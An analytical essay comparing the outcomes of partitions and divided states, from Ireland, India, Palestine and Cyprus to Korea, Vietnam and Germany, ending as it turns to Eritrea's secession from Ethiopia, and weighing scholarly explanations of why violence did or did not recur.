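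An attempt at power sharing collapsed within five months in 1974, after Protestant workers went on strike against it. The Good Friday Agreement of 1998 has lasted much longer. Under it, unionists and nationalists govern together, and each side can block important decisions. The agreement left the border where it was. Ireland gave up its constitutional claim to the north, and the British and Irish governments agreed that Northern Ireland would stay in the United Kingdom unless a majority of its people voted to leave.

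The agreement was only one cause of the peace. Yearly deaths had already fallen from more than eighty in 1993 to about ten in 1995, after the main paramilitary groups declared ceasefires. Membership of the European Union had made it easier for Britain and Ireland to cooperate, and O'Leary thinks unionists became more willing to share power because Catholics might one day outnumber them. Still, the agreement gave the armed groups' political allies a reason to keep the ceasefires. Republicans who rejected it killed 29 people with a bomb in Omagh in August 1998, but since the early 2000s political violence has usually killed no more than a few people a year.

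The power-sharing institutions remain fragile. Disputes between the parties left Northern Ireland without a working executive for about five of the seven years before February 2024, when it returned with a nationalist first minister for the first time. Unionists chose the six counties to secure a Protestant majority, but in the 2021 census 45.7 percent of people had a Catholic background and 43.5 percent a Protestant one. Polls still show more support for staying in the United Kingdom than for a united Ireland.

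Defenders of partition can blame the Troubles on a badly chosen border, as O'Leary says they tend to do. A four-county Northern Ireland would have had a Protestant majority in every county and fewer Catholics who did not want to be part of it. But it would still have contained Derry, south Armagh and Belfast, where some 1,500 of the deaths in the Troubles occurred. A border that did not follow county lines could have put Derry and south Armagh in the south. No sensible border could have done the same for Catholic west Belfast, where the alternative was to move people.

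O'Leary blames the breakdown of 1969 on the unionist government's loss of control, not on the mixing of Catholics and Protestants as such. The timing supports him, because the two groups lived on the same side of an unchanged border during the quiet decades before 1969, during the Troubles and after 1998. Mixing therefore cannot by itself explain why the violence rose and fell. The way the north was governed changed far more. Partition may still be partly to blame, since the six-county line gave one party its permanent majority. But redrawing the line was probably not the only remedy, and proposing to redraw it might have been dangerous. O'Leary once thought the threat of a new partition could push the parties into a deal. He later regretted publishing the idea, and he warns that such threats usually encourage each side to drive people out before the line is settled.

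### India and Pakistan in 1947

The Muslim League, led by Muhammad Ali Jinnah, began demanding separate statehood for India's Muslims only in 1940. According to Dubnov and Robson, scholars still disagree about whether Jinnah wanted a separate state or was bargaining for more power in a united one. In 1946 Britain proposed a loose federation of three groups of provinces. The Indian National Congress, the main nationalist party, accepted the plan and then rejected it. The League had been willing to cooperate, but it then withdrew too and called a "Direct Action Day" for 16 August. Thousands of people died in the riots that followed in Calcutta, and violence spread across northern India over the next year.

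This sequence does not settle whether fear led to partition or the prospect of partition caused the fear. Mass killing began well before the British and Indian leaders agreed to partition in June 1947, and by then it was probably extreme enough to meet Kaufmann's condition for separation. But the League had been demanding Pakistan for six years when the riots started, so O'Leary and Bose can still attribute them to the prospect of partition.

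By 1947 partition also had popular support. In May of that year, Bose's grandfather, a Congress politician, tried to keep Bengal together as an independent state in which Hindus and Muslims would share power. Bose shares his grandfather's dislike of partition but concedes that the plan failed because it lacked support in Bengal itself. Hindus made up 43 percent of the population, and most of them preferred to divide the province.

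Lord Mountbatten, the last British viceroy, arrived in 1947 with instructions to complete the withdrawal by June 1948 and brought the date forward to 15 August 1947. Legislators in Bengal and the Punjab voted in two groups, one from the Muslim-majority districts and one from the rest, and a majority in either group was enough to divide the province. In the Punjab, O'Leary reports, the western group voted against partition by 99 to 27, and the eastern group voted for it by 50 to 22. Partition went ahead although the members as a whole had opposed it by 121 to 77.

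Cyril Radcliffe, a British lawyer who had never been to India, chaired the boundary commissions for both provinces. Congress and the League each chose two judges for each commission. The judges deadlocked, and Radcliffe made the hard decisions himself. *The 1947 Partition* (Chester, 2002) describes how poorly prepared he was. He arrived on 8 July and only then learned that he had to finish by 15 August. His colleagues were lawyers who knew as little about drawing borders as he did, and they had no time for surveys. His instructions were to separate adjoining Muslim-majority areas from adjoining non-Muslim-majority areas, but also to consider "other factors", which nobody defined.

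The line in the Punjab gave India about 62 percent of the land and 55 percent of the people. It ran between Lahore and Amritsar, cut through the Sikh homeland, and left large minorities on both sides. O'Leary calculates that in Bengal each side's share of the land was close to its share of the population, and that each had a minority of about 29 percent. He says this was almost perfectly fair by two common standards, an equitable division of land and more homogeneous successor states, but that one could as justly call the result two large Northern Irelands. Radcliffe also gave Pakistan the Chittagong Hill Tracts, where only 3 percent of people were Muslim, apparently because of the area's economic ties to the port of Chittagong. Hill peoples there fought an insurgency against Bangladesh from the 1970s until 1997.

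Radcliffe finished drawing the border on 12 August, but Mountbatten withheld it until after independence. He said publicly that he did not want to spoil the celebrations, but Chester finds that his main private concern was to avoid making Britain look responsible for the disorder that would follow. The governor of the Punjab, Evan Jenkins, had begged Mountbatten for advance notice, saying that "even a few hours would be better than none". For two days India and Pakistan had no announced border. Some districts flew both flags, and Pakistani officials started work in places that turned out to be in India. After the announcement on 17 August, the forces in the border districts could not stop the massacres.

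Nobody knows how many people died, and estimates vary widely:

| Source | Deaths | People displaced |
|---|---|---|
| O'Leary | 200,000 to 500,000 in the estimates he finds credible; others give up to 2 million | perhaps 15 million |
| Chester | 500,000 to 1 million | 10 to 12 million |
| Dubnov and Robson | 1 to 2 million | about 15 million |

Men on all sides also raped and abducted women. Chester cites official estimates of 50,000 Muslim women abducted in India and 33,000 Hindu and Sikh women abducted in Pakistan. The religious makeup of whole cities changed. Karachi was nearly half Hindu in 1941 and had almost no Hindus left by 1950.

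Chester thinks better preparation might have saved lives. Some of the violence just before the border was announced grew out of rumours about where it would run. She argues that the leaders should have allowed time before the transfer of power to survey, mark and announce the border and, if necessary, help people move. Kaufmann, by O'Leary's account, similarly blames the deaths in the Punjab on the failure to protect refugees, whom the authorities sent by train through a war zone. But no border could have neatly divided the Punjab's Hindus, Muslims and Sikhs, so Chester does not claim that a much better line was available. Bose doubts that anyone could have separated the three groups in an orderly way, given that the leaders agreed on partition only ten weeks before independence.

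The rushed timetable probably made the Punjab massacres worse, and it certainly left the authorities less able to stop them, but it does not explain why the Punjab was so much more violent than Bengal. Radcliffe drew both borders on the same timetable, and Mountbatten delayed both announcements, yet far fewer people died in Bengal in August 1947. The Punjab had many recently demobilised soldiers, and its Sikhs faced the division of their land and holy places.

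The large minorities in Bengal created a different danger. The historian Dirk Moses, whose work Johnson discusses, uses the phrase "communal hostage taking" for the idea that each state will treat its minority well so that the other does the same. But violence against one minority can also provoke violence against the other. In 1950 attacks on Hindus in East Bengal and on Muslims in West Bengal provoked each other, and more than a million people fled across the border. Migration continued for decades, so the Bengal border took much longer to settle than Radcliffe's other border, although it was less violent.

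### Kashmir, Bangladesh and India's northeast

Radcliffe had no say over Kashmir because it was a princely state, whose ruler could choose between India and Pakistan. Kashmir had a Muslim majority and a Hindu ruler, who hesitated until armed tribesmen invaded from Pakistan in October 1947. He then joined India in return for military help. The war that followed left the territory divided. Jawaharlal Nehru, India's first prime minister, promised a referendum on its future, but India never held one.

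India and Pakistan fought over Kashmir again in 1965 and 1999, and an insurgency against Indian rule began there in 1989. Their other major war, in 1971, started in East Pakistan. Most of their wars have therefore concerned a territory that the 1947 partition did not allocate. This is the best evidence from the three cases that an incomplete partition was the problem. If the British had applied Radcliffe's rule about adjoining majority areas to Kashmir, the Muslim-majority Kashmir Valley would probably have gone to Pakistan.

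It is less clear that an award would have prevented the wars. Parts of Kashmir had Hindu or Buddhist majorities, so the same rule would have required dividing Kashmir too, and India might have refused to give up the valley. Both countries also had a reason to want Kashmir because it contains the headwaters of rivers that irrigate the Punjab. Dubnov and Robson see postponing such questions as typical of partitions. If they are right, advocates cannot treat Kashmir as an accidental omission, since the parties could agree on a partition quickly partly because they left out the hardest question.

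India and Pakistan were able to cooperate over water, at least for a time. The new border cut through an irrigation system that British engineers had built for a single province. Radcliffe hoped for joint control, but within months Indian and Pakistani soldiers were fighting over one set of canal gates. In 1960 the two governments signed the Indus Waters Treaty, which divided the rivers between them. In 2002, Chester called the treaty a rare success.

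The treaty survived the later wars, but India suspended it in April 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people, most of them Hindu tourists, near the Kashmiri town of Pahalgam. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck targets in Pakistan and Pakistani-held Kashmir, and the two nuclear powers attacked each other with missiles, drones and artillery until a ceasefire on 10 May. Dozens of people died. At the end of 2025 the ceasefire was holding, but the treaty was still suspended and the two governments were no closer to agreeing on Kashmir.

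Partition failed in a different way when Bangladesh seceded from Pakistan. Pakistan began as two territories about a thousand miles apart. Politicians and soldiers from the west dominated the state, although most of its people lived in the east and spoke Bengali. An eastern party won a national majority in the 1970 election, and in March 1971 the army began a campaign of mass killing in the east to stop the party from taking power. Estimates of the dead range from about 300,000 to the Bangladeshi government's figure of 3 million, and some ten million refugees fled to India. India invaded in December, and Pakistan's forces in the east surrendered within two weeks.

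Bose points out that Bengal's Muslims had enthusiastically supported Pakistan in 1947. Less than 25 years later, many of them considered the division between Bengalis and West Pakistanis more important than the one between Muslims and Hindus. Bangladesh's secession bears out the warning that separated groups can divide again along new lines. It is also evidence that the partition was poorly designed. The Muslim League's 1940 resolution had called for "independent States" in the northwest and east, which could have meant two Muslim countries from the start. That might have avoided the 1971 war, although an independent East Bengal would still have had a large Hindu minority. Bangladesh and Pakistan have not fought since, but Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl note that India lies between them, which would make another war hard to fight.

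Refugees spread the effects of both partitions to India's northeast. In Tripura, indigenous peoples fell from about half the population in the early 1940s to less than a third by 1981, and the arrival of Bengali refugees set off an insurgency. Armed groups fought for decades, and the last two signed a peace agreement with the Indian government in 2024. In neighbouring Assam, resentment of Bengali migrants, including those who arrived during the 1971 war, led to a mass movement from 1979 to 1985. In 1983, villagers killed around 2,000 Bengali-speaking Muslims in a single day at Nellie. A separatist insurgency that began in the same period has weakened greatly, but one faction did not join the peace agreement that another signed in 2023.

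Partition was only one cause of conflict in India's northeast. Bengalis had already been moving to Assam under British rule, and the Naga insurgency grew out of a separate demand for independence. Partition's role is clearest in Tripura, where refugees came mainly because of the new border. A well-run population transfer might have spared some of them violence on the way, but they would still have needed somewhere to settle, and if they had settled in Tripura, its indigenous peoples would still have become a minority.

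### Palestine

In Palestine, serious communal violence came before any official plan for partition. Britain had promised in 1917 to support a "national home" for the Jewish people in Palestine, and after the First World War it governed the territory under a League of Nations mandate. Jewish immigration and land purchases alarmed the Arab majority. Riots in 1929 killed nearly 250 people, and an Arab revolt began in 1936. In 1937 a royal commission under Lord Peel proposed separate Jewish and Arab states. Dubnov and Robson report that the plan would have moved about 300,000 Arabs and 1,250 Jews. Zionist leaders, who sought a Jewish state, accepted the principle of partition but wanted more land. Arab leaders rejected partition. In 1938 a second commission found the plan unworkable.

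The order of events therefore gives little support to the idea that a proposed border created the conflict. Palestinian leaders, however, objected that an empire was bringing in settlers and denying the majority self-government. They did not see the conflict as a security dilemma between two local peoples. Some British ministers agreed with much of this. O'Leary quotes Anthony Eden, then foreign secretary, telling the cabinet in 1937 that the problem came from a steady flow of immigrants. On this view, partition rewarded the policy that had caused the violence.

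Britain handed the question of Palestine to the United Nations in 1947. A committee of eleven states heard extensively from Zionist organisations, but the Palestinian leadership boycotted it, denying that the UN had any authority to divide the country. A majority of the committee proposed a Jewish state on 56 percent of the territory, an Arab state on 43 percent, and international control of Jerusalem. Jews made up about a third of Palestine's population. The proposed Jewish state would have contained around 500,000 Jews and more than 400,000 Arabs, a proportionally larger minority than Northern Ireland had at its creation.

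The two states would also have been hard to defend. O'Leary uses an index that divides the length of a state's border by the circumference of a circle with the same area. Palestine under the mandate scored 1.5 and the proposed Jewish state 3.3. Kaufmann and Posen would expect each side to gain by attacking first where a long border runs between intermingled populations.

The UN General Assembly approved the plan to partition Palestine in November 1947, but nobody carried it out. Britain abstained from the vote and prepared to leave, and the UN had no force of its own to impose the border. Fighting between Jewish and Arab forces there began almost immediately. In May 1948 Israel declared independence, and the neighbouring Arab states invaded.

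About 6,000 Israeli Jews and more than 10,000 Arabs died in the war, according to O'Leary. Some 750,000 Palestinians became refugees, and Israel did not let them return. Dubnov and Robson write that Zionist forces expelled them, while O'Leary refers to both expulsion and flight. More than half a million Jews later left or were driven out of Arab countries. The 1949 armistice agreements left Israel with about 78 percent of the former mandate, Jordan with the West Bank and Egypt with Gaza, and no Palestinian state came into being.

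Israel fought its Arab neighbours again in 1956, 1967 and 1973. In 1967 it captured the West Bank and Gaza, which put all of the former mandate under one government's control. It has since settled hundreds of thousands of its citizens in the West Bank. In the 1990s the Oslo agreements gave a new Palestinian Authority limited powers in parts of the occupied territories, but the two sides never agreed on a final border. Israel withdrew its settlers and soldiers from inside Gaza in 2005, and the Islamist movement Hamas seized control there in 2007.

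On 7 October 2023 Hamas and its allies killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took about 250 hostages. By the end of 2025, Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 70,000 Palestinians killed in Israel's response. A ceasefire took effect in October 2025, with Israeli troops still in control of about half of Gaza. In November the UN Security Council authorised an international force for the territory. More than 150 countries now recognise a Palestinian state, including Britain and France since September 2025. But Palestine has little control over the territory it claims, which makes its position nearly the reverse of Northern Cyprus's.

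Dubnov and Robson think that partition turned a difficult regional conflict into an apparently insoluble international one. Alexander Downes, whose work Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl discuss, uses the history of Palestine to argue for partition over power sharing. The two sides are partly judging different things. The war of 1948 followed the announcement of a partition plan that depended on outside enforcement, which no power was prepared to provide, so it is fair to count the war against partition. The violence since 1967 is harder to attribute to partition. It took place under an occupation that had erased the armistice line as a boundary between governments, so it is weaker evidence of how two sovereign states would have behaved.

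Even some strong critics of partition do not want to reverse it in Palestine. Bose considers Israel and Palestine one of the rare cases where two states are the only workable basis for a settlement. O'Leary accepts that the original partition may have been wrong but thinks a single state for both peoples would probably not work after what has happened since 1948.

Their position does not depend on the theory that mixing itself causes violence, and that theory fits this case poorly. After 2005 no Israeli civilians lived in Gaza, and a fortified barrier surrounded it. Its people were about as separate from Israel as a neighbouring population can be, yet Gaza became the site of the deadliest fighting in the conflict's history. About a fifth of Israel's citizens are Arabs, who, unlike the people of Gaza, can vote in the state that controls their borders. They have long faced discrimination, and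 there have been serious riots in mixed cities, most recently in 2021, but they have taken far less part in the violence than Palestinians in the occupied territories.

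## Korea, Vietnam, Germany and Cyprus: divisions backed by outside powers

In Ireland, India and Palestine, the people on either side of the line differed in religion or nationality, and the imperial power was leaving. In Korea, Vietnam and Germany, the line divided a single people with a common language. The two sides disagreed about whether communists should govern, and outside powers stayed to arm and protect both. These divisions test Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl's view that groups divided by something other than ethnicity may also be unable to trust a common government. Germany's division ended peacefully and Vietnam's in conquest. Korea's has lasted more than eighty years, with a war near the beginning that killed millions.

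Cyprus is divided along ethnic lines, but there too a foreign army backs the division. Scholars disagree about whether that army or the separation of Greeks and Turks has kept the peace.

### Korea

Japan had ruled Korea since 1910. As it prepared to surrender in August 1945, Soviet troops were entering northern Korea, and the nearest American troops were hundreds of miles away. Two American officers in Washington had about half an hour to propose a boundary between a Soviet and an American zone. Working from a National Geographic map, they chose the 38th parallel because it put the capital, Seoul, on the American side. Stalin accepted the line, which followed no older division of the country. The officers meant it only to settle where each army would disarm the Japanese.

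The American and Soviet occupiers could not agree on a government for all of Korea, so in 1948 each helped set up a separate state. Both states claimed the whole peninsula, and the northern constitution named Seoul as the capital. Kim Il Sung in the North and Syngman Rhee in the South both wanted to unify the country by force. The Americans distrusted Rhee and so refused to give him tanks, but the Soviet Union gave Kim many. American combat troops left in June 1949. Stalin approved an invasion in early 1950, and the North attacked on 25 June.

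By September the North held all of Korea except the southeastern corner. An American-led United Nations force drove the North's army back, then tried to unify the country by advancing towards the Chinese border, which brought China into the war. The front settled near the 38th parallel in 1951, but fighting continued there for two more years. Between two and three million people died, most of them civilians. In the summer of 1950, South Korean soldiers and police executed tens of thousands of suspected leftists. This supports Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl's point that a political label can be as hard to escape as an ethnic one.

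An armistice stopped the fighting in Korea in July 1953 and created a demilitarised zone four kilometres wide, but no peace treaty followed. The United States signed a defence treaty with the South that year and has kept troops there ever since. The Soviet Union and China made similar promises to the North in 1961. Korea has not had another full-scale war, but the conflict has continued to kill people. In the late 1960s, raids and ambushes around the zone killed several hundred soldiers, enough to count as renewed conflict under Johnson's threshold of 25 deaths in a year. North Korean agents blew up a South Korean airliner in 1987, killing 115 people. The division also separated families for life. More than 130,000 South Koreans have registered as having relatives in the North, and most of those who registered have since died.

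North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, so its arsenal cannot explain most of this long peace. American weapons may explain more, since the United States kept nuclear arms in South Korea from 1958 to 1991 and still promises to defend the country with its nuclear arsenal. The North's weapons now make it far more dangerous for anyone to advance into its territory, as UN forces did in 1950.

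For decades the two governments agreed that Korea should one day be a single country, but the North has now abandoned that aim. In December 2023 its leader, Kim Jong Un, declared that the two Koreas were hostile states at war. *Peace First* (Choi, 2026) describes how the North then demolished its monuments to unification, walled off the road and rail links, and disbanded the agencies that had dealt with the South. The military hotlines no longer work. The North amended its constitution in March 2026 and published the text online that November. *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026) reports that the amended text no longer mentions peaceful unification and treats South Korea as a separate country, but does not specify where the border runs.

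South Korea's constitution still requires its government to seek peaceful unification. President Lee Jae Myung has promised not to absorb the North and to respect its system. In its 2026 white paper, his government calls the relationship a peaceful two-state one that is still heading towards unification. Speakers at a forum in Seoul in November warned that such an approach could make the division permanent (Park, 2026, *Experts warn 2-state approach could make Korean division permanent*).

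Chapman and Roeder's theory gives some reason to welcome the North's decision to give up its claim to the South, since a state that no longer claims its neighbour's land has one less reason to invade. The border has shown little sign of becoming calmer so far. In September 2026 a mine in the demilitarised zone wounded three South Korean soldiers. An investigation concluded that the mine was North Korean-made, but the North denied responsibility. The North tested more missiles in October. Choi mainly worries that a minor clash could grow into a war because the two armies have no working channel for managing a crisis. Giving up the claim does not reduce that danger, and the North cut the channels as part of the same change of policy.

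### Vietnam

In 1954 the communist-led Viet Minh defeated France, which had ruled Vietnam as a colony. A peace conference in Geneva drew a line near the 17th parallel. The Viet Minh's forces were to gather north of it, and the French and their Vietnamese allies south of it. The conference declared the line provisional and called for national elections in July 1956. Ngo Dinh Diem, who took over in the south, had not signed the agreement and refused to hold the elections, which he would probably have lost. The United States supported him.

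The settlement also let anyone cross the line for 300 days. Between 800,000 and a million people went south, many of them Catholics, and perhaps 100,000 went north, mostly Viet Minh soldiers and their families. This largely voluntary transfer sorted people by political allegiance, but incompletely. The Viet Minh left several thousand organisers in the south, where they had many more sympathisers. Diem's police hunted them, some began to fight back, and in 1959 the leaders in Hanoi authorised an armed struggle to overthrow him.

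Kaufmann's account of people stranded by a border and rescuers on the other side fits these events well, although everyone involved was Vietnamese. The Viet Minh's supporters in the south were in effect a residual minority. Fear for their safety explains only part of what Hanoi did, because its leaders had never accepted the dividing line and would have wanted the south even if every communist had left it.

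The United States sent combat troops to South Vietnam in 1965 and had more than half a million there by 1969. They could not end the insurgency or stop the North from sending men and weapons through Laos. Under the Paris agreement of January 1973, the Americans left, but some 150,000 North Vietnamese soldiers stayed in the South. President Nixon privately assured the South's president that the United States would respond with force if the North broke the agreement. Congress then banned further American combat operations in Indochina and cut aid to the South. The North captured a southern province in January 1975, saw that the Americans did not react, and took Saigon on 30 April.

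Estimates of Vietnamese deaths range from about one million to more than three million. North and south have not fought since the North won, so conquest did better than partition if the only measure is whether fighting resumed. But the victors sent several hundred thousand people to prison camps, and roughly 800,000 escaped by boat over the next twenty years.

### Germany

The Allies agreed on zones of occupation in 1944, before they had conquered Germany. As relations between them broke down, the American, British and French zones became West Germany in 1949 and the Soviet zone became East Germany. West Germany's constitution called on all Germans to complete the country's unity. For years the West German government claimed to speak for the whole nation and threatened to break off relations with any country that recognised East Germany.

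East and West Germany never went to war, though their border was one of the most heavily armed in the world. East Germany's rulers had more to fear from their own people than from a West German invasion. Soviet tanks crushed an uprising there in 1953. About three million people had gone west by 1961, when the government built the Berlin Wall to keep the rest in. At least 140 people died at the wall. Governments in ethnic partitions have often driven out members of the other group, but East Germany struggled to keep its people, because any of its citizens could become a West German by crossing the border.

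In 1972 East and West Germany agreed to respect each other's borders, and both joined the United Nations the next year, though West Germany still refused to treat the East as a foreign country. East Germany went further in 1974, deleting references to the German nation and to reunification from its constitution, much as North Korea has now done. The change did not make the division permanent, and East Germany ceased to exist in 1990.

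East Germany's collapse began when the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, declined to rescue it. More than 300,000 Soviet troops stayed in their barracks in 1989 while protests spread and the Berlin Wall opened. In March 1990 East Germans voted for parties that wanted rapid unification, and in October the East joined West Germany. The former occupying powers agreed by treaty to give up their remaining rights. In return, the united country accepted its border with Poland and a limit on the size of its army.

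Germany is the most hopeful of the ideological cases, but it is weak evidence about how to settle a civil war. East and West Germans had not been killing each other before the division, so there was no war to resume. Reunification also depended on many East Germans no longer wanting a separate communist state, a change that has no obvious parallel where the two sides define themselves by descent or religion.

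### Why the outcomes differed

China and Taiwan are a fourth case. After losing the Chinese civil war in 1949, the Nationalist government fled to Taiwan with more than a million soldiers and civilians. For decades both governments claimed to rule all of China. When the Korean War began, the United States sent its navy into the Taiwan Strait, which probably saved Taiwan from an invasion. The two sides have fought over small islands near the Chinese coast and gone through several crises, but there has been no full-scale war.

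Rival claims to the whole country made war possible in all four places, but they do not explain why it broke out in some and not others. Dropping a claim does not always make war less likely. In 1991 Taiwan's government in effect gave up its ambition to retake the mainland, but China still claims Taiwan, and in 2005 it passed a law authorising force if the island secedes. Earlier, both governments had at least agreed that there was one China. A formal declaration of independence by Taiwan would now be among the most likely causes of a war.

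Outside protection fits the record better:

| Place and period | Outside protection | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 1949–50 | American combat troops had left; no defence treaty | The North invaded |
| South Korea since 1953 | American troops and a defence treaty | Raids and clashes, no full-scale war |
| South Vietnam, 1965–73 | More than 500,000 American troops at the peak | War throughout |
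| South Vietnam, 1973–75 | American troops had left; aid was shrinking | The North conquered the South |
| West Germany, 1955–90 | Allied troops and membership of NATO | No war |
| Taiwan since 1950 | The American navy and, until 1980, a defence treaty | Crises and shelling, no full-scale war |

South Vietnam from 1965 to 1973 is the exception. American troops arrived in the middle of a war that the other side was already fighting from inside the country, so they had to win it rather than only deter an attack, as troops stationed behind a quiet line do. Geography also made South Vietnam harder to protect than South Korea. It had a long western border that its enemies could cross almost anywhere, whereas South Korea has the sea on three sides and a land border about 250 kilometres long. South Korea's army had also largely destroyed the guerrillas in its own territory by the mid-1950s.

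One weakness of the comparison is that the United States chose whom to protect. It may have stayed longest where the line was easiest to hold, in which case some of the peace in the table is due to terrain. The Korean War may also have discouraged another one, since each side had tried to conquer the other and failed with enormous losses. Still, attacks followed quickly when protection ended. North Korea invaded the South a year after American combat troops left, and South Vietnam fell two years after American combat troops left there.

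The balance of force between the two halves matters less when an outside guarantee is firm. West Germany alone could not have stopped the Soviet army, and Taiwan is far smaller than China. A guarantor can also restrain the side it protects. In 1953, Rhee refused to sign the armistice and wanted to keep fighting, but he could not do so without American support.

The commitment problem can arise without an ethnic difference. Koreans on both sides of the line had reason to think that a government run by their enemies would kill them, and separate armies have protected each state from the other since 1953. In these cases, an outside guarantee solved the problem more reliably than partition alone did. The guarantees did not help people who lived under a government they had not chosen, as millions of East Germans showed by leaving.

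### Cyprus: from power sharing to partition

Cyprus passed from Ottoman to British control in 1878. The Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, recounts how two incompatible movements later grew up there. Greek Cypriots overwhelmingly wanted *enosis*, union with Greece, and the armed organisation EOKA fought for it from 1955. Turkish Cypriots demanded *taksim*, the partition of the island. Cyprus became independent in 1960 under a treaty that ruled out both union and partition, with a constitution that shared power between the two communities.

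The constitution gave Turkish Cypriots, who were 18 percent of the population, 30 percent of parliamentary seats, cabinet posts and civil service jobs. The president was a Greek Cypriot and the vice-president a Turkish Cypriot, and each could veto decisions on defence and foreign affairs. Tax laws needed a majority of each community's members of parliament. Britain, Greece and Turkey guaranteed the arrangement, and each reserved a right to act alone to restore it.

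Power-sharing in Cyprus lasted three years. Greek Cypriots resented the quotas and vetoes, and the two sides deadlocked over taxes, the army and separate town councils. In November 1963 President Makarios proposed thirteen amendments, which would have removed the vetoes and cut the Turkish Cypriots' share of public posts. Turkey rejected them, and fighting broke out in December. By the following August more than 500 people had died, most of them Turkish Cypriots. About 25,000 Turkish Cypriots, roughly a quarter of the community, fled their homes, many of them into armed enclaves that covered a few percent of the island. UN peacekeepers arrived in March 1964 and have been there since.

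A more serious crisis came in November 1967, when Greek Cypriot forces attacked two villages and killed more than twenty Turkish Cypriots. Turkey threatened to invade, and Greece withdrew thousands of soldiers it had secretly sent to the island. The two communities opened talks the next year. According to Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl, all the political violence from then until 1974 was among Greeks. The group EOKA B attacked moderates who favoured a settlement with the Turks.

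On 15 July 1974, Greek officers overthrew Makarios on the orders of the military dictatorship in Athens and installed a former EOKA gunman as president. Turkey, citing its rights as a guarantor, invaded five days later. The dictatorship and the new regime in Cyprus both collapsed within days. Peace talks followed, but on 14 August Turkey launched a second offensive and captured more than a third of the island. The coup had already failed by then, so the aim of reversing it cannot explain the second offensive.

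Several thousand people died or disappeared. More than 160,000 Greek Cypriots fled or were forced south, and about 50,000 Turkish Cypriots went north. Roughly a third of the island's population lost their homes. The north declared independence in 1983. The International Crisis Group notes that there has been almost no bloodshed since the invasion.

### What keeps the peace in Cyprus

Johnson sees Cyprus as evidence for his theory that partition prevents renewed war if it separates the warring groups completely. His index measures the degree of separation, with 100 meaning complete. The enclaves of 1963–64 scored 34.6 because most Turkish Cypriots still lived outside them, while the partition of 1974 scored 100. War returned after the enclaves formed but has not returned since the 1974 partition.

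Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl credit Turkey's threats to invade instead, and they blame the war of 1974 on the coup. Their account fits the timing much better. Settlement patterns changed far less between 1964 and 1974 than violence did, and the turning points were Turkey's threat in 1967 and the coup. Johnson's data also record the earlier partition as failing within two years, probably because heavy fighting continued into August 1964. This early date makes the failure look like a direct result of the enclaves. A war that came ten years later, after a coup planned in Athens, is much weaker evidence against the enclaves.

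Outside intervention and mixed settlement partly overlap as explanations. Turkey justified its invasion by the danger to Turkish Cypriots, most of whom lived scattered among Greeks. If they had all lived behind a defensible line in 1974, Turkey would have had less reason to invade, or at least a worse excuse. The danger was real once the war began. On the day of Turkey's second offensive, Greek Cypriot gunmen began massacring the inhabitants of Turkish Cypriot villages that the Turkish army had not reached. Mixed settlement had left those villagers defenceless, although it did not start the war.

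The breakdown of 1963 also owed more to the Cypriots' own leaders, who deadlocked over the constitution, than to outsiders, although Greece and Turkey had encouraged rival ambitions on the island. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl conclude from Cyprus that ethnic power sharing need not be unstable. The quiet years after 1967 are weak evidence for this, because Turkish Cypriots had left the government in 1963 and were running their own enclaves instead of sharing power.

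The Turkish garrison of tens of thousands seems to have mattered more to the peace in Cyprus since 1974 than complete separation. In the summer of 1975, nearly a year after the ceasefire, about 10,000 Greek Cypriots still lived in the north and about 8,000 Turkish Cypriots in the south, yet the war did not resume. Most of them moved later. In 2003 the authorities in the north opened crossing points that had been closed for almost thirty years, and people have crossed millions of times since, with very little violence. But visiting is different from living side by side, and nobody has tried large-scale mixing without the Turkish army present.

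The outside powers' motives also changed. Greece has been a democracy since 1974, and no Greek government since then has tried to annex Cyprus. Greece and Turkey both belong to NATO, and Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl think the alliance's "watchful eye" helped prevent another war. If the main danger was a reckless government in Athens, that danger ended the same month Turkey invaded, and both the garrison and the separation contributed less to the peace than either side of the debate supposes.

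Most plans for reunifying Cyprus would let some displaced people return and withdraw most Turkish troops. In a 2004 vote on a UN plan of this kind, 65 percent of Turkish Cypriot voters accepted it, but 76 percent of Greek Cypriot voters rejected it, partly because some Turkish troops would have stayed and Turkey would have kept its rights as a guarantor. Talks in Switzerland collapsed in 2017, largely over the same issue. Many Greek Cypriots see the Turkish army as the main threat to them, while many Turkish Cypriots see it as their only reliable protection.

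The talks have recently revived. Tufan Erhürman, who favours a federation, won the Turkish Cypriot leadership in October 2025, and on 9 November 2026 he and the Greek Cypriot president, Nikos Christodoulides, agreed to open two more crossing points. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief to host Cypriot leaders in New York* reports that they are due to meet the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, on 10 December, and that an earlier agreement to open four crossings failed. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus’ buffer zone remains fragile, UNSG warns in Unficyp report* (2026) describes a July report in which Guterres called the situation in the buffer zone fragile. His concerns included military activity along the ceasefire lines and threats to peacekeepers.

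## Secessions and break-ups since 1990

The Cold War divisions depended on foreign soldiers and weapons, and so did some governments that were fighting separatists. When the Soviet Union cut aid to its allies and then broke up, new states appeared in Africa, the Caucasus and eastern Europe. Some emerged from long wars and others from negotiations. Several later went to war with the state they had left or fell into civil war. In some of these wars one side tried to undo the separation, while others were fought over where the border ran or who would govern on one side of it.

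### Eritrea and Ethiopia

Eritrea was an Italian colony until the Second World War. The United Nations joined it to Ethiopia in 1952 as a self-governing territory, and ten years later Emperor Haile Selassie abolished its self-government. By then Eritreans had begun an armed struggle that lasted thirty years. Their main movement eventually allied with rebels from Tigray, the Ethiopian region next to Eritrea, against the Soviet-backed military regime that had replaced the emperor. In May 1991 the Eritreans captured their capital, Asmara, and a coalition led by the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF) took Addis Ababa. The new Ethiopian government agreed to a referendum, and in April 1993 more than 99 percent of Eritrean voters chose independence.

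Eritrea's secession from Ethiopia had a better start than most that follow a long war. Ethiopia recognised Eritrea at once, former allies governed both countries, and landlocked Ethiopia could keep using the Eritrean port of Assab. But the two governments had not marked their border, and when Eritrea replaced their shared currency with its own in 1997, they quarrelled over how to pay for trade. In May 1998, after a shooting incident near the small town of Badme, Eritrean troops seized the town from Ethiopia.

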